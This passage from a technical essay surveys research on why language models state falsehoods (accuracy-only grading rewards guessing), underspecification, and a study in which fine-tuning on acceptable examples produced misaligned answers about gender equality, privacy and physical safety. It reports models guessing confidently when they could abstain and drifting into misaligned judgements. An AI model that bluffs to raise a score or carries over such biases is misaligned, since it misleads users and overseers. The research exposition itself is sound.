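Suppose a model's training texts never mention a certain person's birthday. When asked for birthdays like this one, people give the true date half the time and say "I don't know" the other half. The model can learn how often people abstain, but not the date. Its expected loss is lowest if it abstains with probability ½ and spreads the other half evenly over 365 dates. It then states a false date 49.9% of the time, and its expected loss is 3.64. A model that abstains 99% of the time states a false date 1% of the time, but its expected loss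 is higher, at 5.26.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by turning the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but false ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The classifier accepts an output if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test set consists half of true texts and half of random members of E. If it gets a share m of the test set wrong, then

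error rate of the model ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model produces outputs above the threshold and how often such outputs occur in true text.

In the birthday example, V contains the true date and "I don't know", and E contains 364 false dates. The classifier wrongly rejects the true date, which makes up a quarter of the test set, so m = 0.25. For the first model, δ is zero and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 49.5%. For the model that abstains 99% of the time, δ is 0.49 and the minimum is about 0.5%.

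The term δ connects this result to stable minima. It equals the slope of the loss as the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold scale up or down together. This slope is zero at a minimum if the network can make that adjustment, so a base model that reaches such a minimum has to guess at facts it could not learn.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory also gives a rough minimum error rate for a base model, equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should state at least about 20% of birthdays incorrectly. The exact theorem subtracts several corrections from this minimum, one of which is (35 + 6·ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, this correction lowers the minimum by 12 percentage points, to about 8%. With a billion examples, the minimum is about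 19%.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and finds that the models behave much as they do on rare concepts, which fits an account of hallucination based on rare facts.

The theorem about facts that appear once assumes that these facts are random and independent, and that each can be written in only one way. Real facts often have partial patterns. For example, a name can hint at a nationality. Neither theorem covers further training, which can move a model away from the minimum of the prediction loss. The researchers point to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterward.

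They argue that false statements survive later training because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed use right-or-wrong grading. If tests deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 1.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% confident.

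In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the team tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced both false and correct answers, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the safeguard. The experiment does not show how much this trade-off affects developers' actual choices. The team proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question itself.

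### Whether false answers are inevitable

Other researchers consider false answers inevitable for every language model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) bases this on the result from computability theory that no program can answer every possible question correctly. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes false answers to the architecture and contrasts this with Kalai and colleagues' view that better incentives would reduce them.

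Kalai and colleagues respond with the counterexample of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never says anything false. The impossibility results apply to systems that must answer every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore says that accuracy will never reach 100% but that models can avoid false statements by abstaining.

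Abstaining requires a model to tell which facts it has learned, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that limited memory makes this hard. If true statements are rare and random among a vast number of plausible ones, a model with limited memory will accept many falsehoods as facts. A standard result on storing sets is that a memory that recognises every stored fact and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the other statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 7 bits per fact, it accepts at least one falsehood in 128, which is about eight per fact if there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact. A memory that may forget some facts can accept fewer falsehoods, so this result describes a trade-off and does not contradict the counterexample.

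### Equal loss, different behaviour on new inputs

A model that perfectly fits true training data may still behave badly on new inputs, because the data may not determine what it should do there. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

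For example, the earlier classifier of shapes and backgrounds has weight w_s on the shape and w_b on the background. Gradient flow changes both weights at the same rate, so w_s − w_b stays constant. This difference is the classifier's output for an image whose shape is 1 and whose background is −1, so training does not change its answer to such an image. Training from (w_s, w_b) = (0.3, 0.1) leads to (0.6, 0.4), and the classifier follows the shape. Training from (0.1, 0.3) leads to (0.4, 0.6), and it follows the background. Both trained classifiers have zero loss on the training data and on any held-out data in which shape and background agree.

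D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour the wrong solution. In one medical data set, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they thought were cancerous. A classifier needs the marks to predict these labels as well as possible, so every well-trained classifier would rely on them and fail in the same way when they are missing. In an underspecified problem, the failures vary from one training run to the next, even if only the random seed changes.

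The researchers looked for such variation with stress tests, which compare results across groups of cases, shift the data in a known way, or change one feature of an input and check the response. They found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In later experiments by Kwok and colleagues and by Ly and Gong, tiny perturbations led to networks that disagreed on many inputs, which is consistent with these findings. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal these differences if the held-out data do not distinguish between the possible solutions, and the stability of the weights cannot reveal them either.

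### Acceptable examples, unacceptable answers

Fine-tuning can cause a related failure even if a developer checks every training example. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (September 2026) trained models on answers that were acceptable in context, then asked them questions to which similar answers would be wrong. For instance, it is reasonable for a farmer to choose animals by sex, but not for an employer to choose staff that way.

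For each of three topics, the team used a language model to write 1,000 training examples and 1,000 matching test questions, and removed the few training answers that a second model judged unacceptable. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
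|---|---|---|---|
| choosing animals by sex | gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| keeping and sharing research data | users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | people's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Unlike emergent misalignment, the damage stayed mostly within the matching topic. On three general alignment tests, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 6.2% of the time, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good examples about users' private data brought the rate back to its original level.

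Bakman and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarity between the model's activations on the training and test questions. These activations were similar before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar directions. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell substantially in most settings, which supports the idea that the similarity helps cause the transfer.

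A linear model shows how this could work. Let the output be w·x, and represent a farming question and a workplace question by vectors a and b of length 1 with a·b = 0.9. Raising the output for a from 0 to 1 by gradient descent adds a to the weights, so the output for b rises to 0.9. Training on a safety example whose vector is at right angles to both a and b does not prevent this. Training on b with a target of 0 keeps its output at 0, although the weights then have to move 2.3 times as far.

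The percentages do not estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such harm. The team wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, and another language model judged the answers. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rate of misaligned answers but left it well above the original level. The team also found a smaller-scale case in Dolly, an existing collection of instructions, where training on 391 harmless examples that ask the model to choose between options led to more unfair judgements about groups of people than training on 391 random ones. The team concludes that inspecting training data is not enough to predict a model's alignment.

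### What the landscape can contribute

Despite these failures, the loss landscape can still be relevant to behaviour on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that patterns in the data shape the landscape, which shapes the mechanisms a network develops, and that these mechanisms determine how it generalises. On this view, two networks with equal loss can behave differently because they compute their answers differently, and a science of alignment should be able to predict which mechanism a data set will produce.

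Part of this chain is well understood in linear networks. If the correct answer for the input 1 is a, then near the origin the sum of the two weights grows like e^(at). A sum that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 after about 2.3 units of time if a = 3, and after about 6.9 if a = 1. If one network contains a copy of the two-weight network for each pattern and training stops at time 4, it has learned the strong pattern (a = 3) but not the weak one (a = 1). In this case, we can predict which behaviour the network has acquired from the landscape, the starting point and the stopping time.

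Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use the free energy formula to describe how training may produce a shortcut even when the intended behaviour fits the data best. Suppose the intended behaviour is complex, while the shortcut fits slightly worse but has a lower local learning coefficient λ. As in the earlier comparison of two solutions, a Bayesian learner then favours the shortcut at first and switches to the intended behaviour only after enough examples.

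They cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that ordinary training can follow this pattern. In these experiments, small transformers learned to infer linear rules from examples. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a solution with a higher estimated λ that had memorised the training tasks. The simpler solution generalised in this case, so a low λ does not show whether a solution is a harmful shortcut or the behaviour the developer wanted.

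The argument still lacks a rigorous link between Bayesian learning and SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also acknowledge that theory offers little guidance on how learned mechanisms respond when the data change, and that reinforcement learning adds a complication because the model's actions influence its later training data. They accept that testing alone may be enough, or that the understanding they call for may be out of reach, but they compare the situation to steam engines, whose safety at high pressures came to depend on theory.

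A direct test would be to train many networks to the same loss on the same data, measure the landscape around each, and use those measurements to predict which networks will fail a stress test before running it. The predictions should be more accurate than those based on held-out loss and other measurements that take little compute. Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of volumes is a start, but one of their two networks was deliberately trained to fail. No such measurement can distinguish between the two pure solutions of the shape-and-background classifier.

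### "Truth-oriented attractors"

Some informal writing about language models proposes a "truth-oriented attractor" that draws a model's answers back towards the truth, sometimes with a competing attractor that draws them towards cautious, evasive replies. Testing such a claim requires first knowing whether it describes movement in the weights, the activations or the text. If the weights move, the claim is about training, and the example with 70% false texts shows that the attractor depends on the data. If the activations or the text move, the weights stay fixed and the claim is about how an answer develops.

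The proposal also needs a rule for how the state changes. For text, this would be the model's procedure for choosing the next token, including the system prompt and the amount of randomness in sampling. Calling such an attractor deep or steep also assumes a potential function, and none is known for text.

Finally, one needs a measure of truth that does not depend on the model's own judgement. Suppose fact-checkers mark each sentence of a long answer as true or false, and that the chance of a true sentence depends only on the sentence before it. Consider two hypothetical models:

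| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of truth after a true sentence | 95% | 40% |
| Chance of truth after a false sentence | 60% | 5% |
| Long-run share of true sentences | 92% | 8% |

In both models, a disturbance's effect on the probability that a statement is true shrinks by a factor of 0.35 with each sentence. The models are equally stable, but one returns to mostly true statements and the other to mostly false ones.

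An experiment could insert a false sentence into answers that are normally true, and a true sentence into answers that are normally false, and let the model continue. If both kinds of answer return to their usual content, the model is stable around its usual answers, whether true or false. If the model has a truth-oriented attractor, the normally true answers should recover and the normally false ones should become true. The researchers would have to fix in advance the questions, the size of the disturbance and the number of sentences allowed for recovery, and include questions on which the training texts are mostly wrong.

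### What a prediction has to state

A prediction about stable behaviour can be tested if it specifies a process, a behaviour and how to measure it, a set of inputs, and a range of changes. Chen and colleagues' guarantee specifies all four. The process is any fine-tuning of the weights, followed by adding fresh random noise before each answer. The behaviour is the average safety score, the inputs are the prompts used to measure it, and the range is a limit on how far fine-tuning moves the weights.
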